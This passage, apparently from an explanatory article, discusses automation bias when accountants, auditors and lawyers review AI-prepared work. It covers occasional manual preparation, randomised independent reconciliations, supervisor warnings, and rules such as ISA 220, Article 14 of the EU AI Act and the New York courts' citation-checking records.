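Some companies might ask staff to prepare part of the accounts by hand from time to time, though the evidence for this is indirect. The colonoscopy study suggests performance can fall within months of introducing AI, and the study of junior auditors suggests preparing work helps people to review it. Neither study tested whether occasional practice prevents the decline, or how often people would need it.

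A firm could make the practice useful in itself by having an accountant prepare one month's supplier reconciliation from the suppliers' own statements, without looking at the AI's version. Comparing the two versions would then be an independent check, and the accountant would also learn where the records are and which suppliers tend to cause trouble. It would be better to choose the month at random, since a predictable schedule would leave the other months open to deliberate tampering.

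A warning from a supervisor takes little effort. In the experiment reported by Accounting Today, a tool's apparent sophistication had no influence on participants when a supervisor was concerned about missed misstatements. Such a warning may lose its effect if a supervisor repeats it every week and nobody finds an error. With results from planted errors, the supervisor could make the warning more specific.

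### What the rules require

ISA 220 (Revised), the international standard on managing the quality of an audit, lists automation bias among the biases that can weaken an auditor's scepticism. It makes the partner in charge responsible for directing and reviewing the team's work. In the United States, the audit file must show who did each piece of work, who reviewed it, and when. An opinion article in Accounting Today reports that the acting chair of the PCAOB warned in a December 2025 speech that relying too much on AI threatens the scepticism audits depend on.

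The EU's AI Act also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, stay aware of this tendency, and override the output. The high-risk list includes systems that judge whether a person is creditworthy, but not ordinary bookkeeping or the drafting of commercial contracts. An AI that edits a company's ledger or loan agreement would therefore normally fall outside this requirement.

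Lawyers must verify AI-assisted work, and the New York courts also want them to keep a record of the citations they checked. A similar record for figures would list each number in a contract, the document the lawyer compared it with, and the lawyer's name. Keeping that record would at least make it harder to sign a loan agreement without looking at the debt limit.

These rules assign responsibility to a person, but none sets a minimum share of errors that the person must find or requires a firm to measure the share its reviewers do find. A firm can therefore have a named reviewer and a complete file for every document without knowing whether its reviewers find nine in ten altered figures or one in ten.
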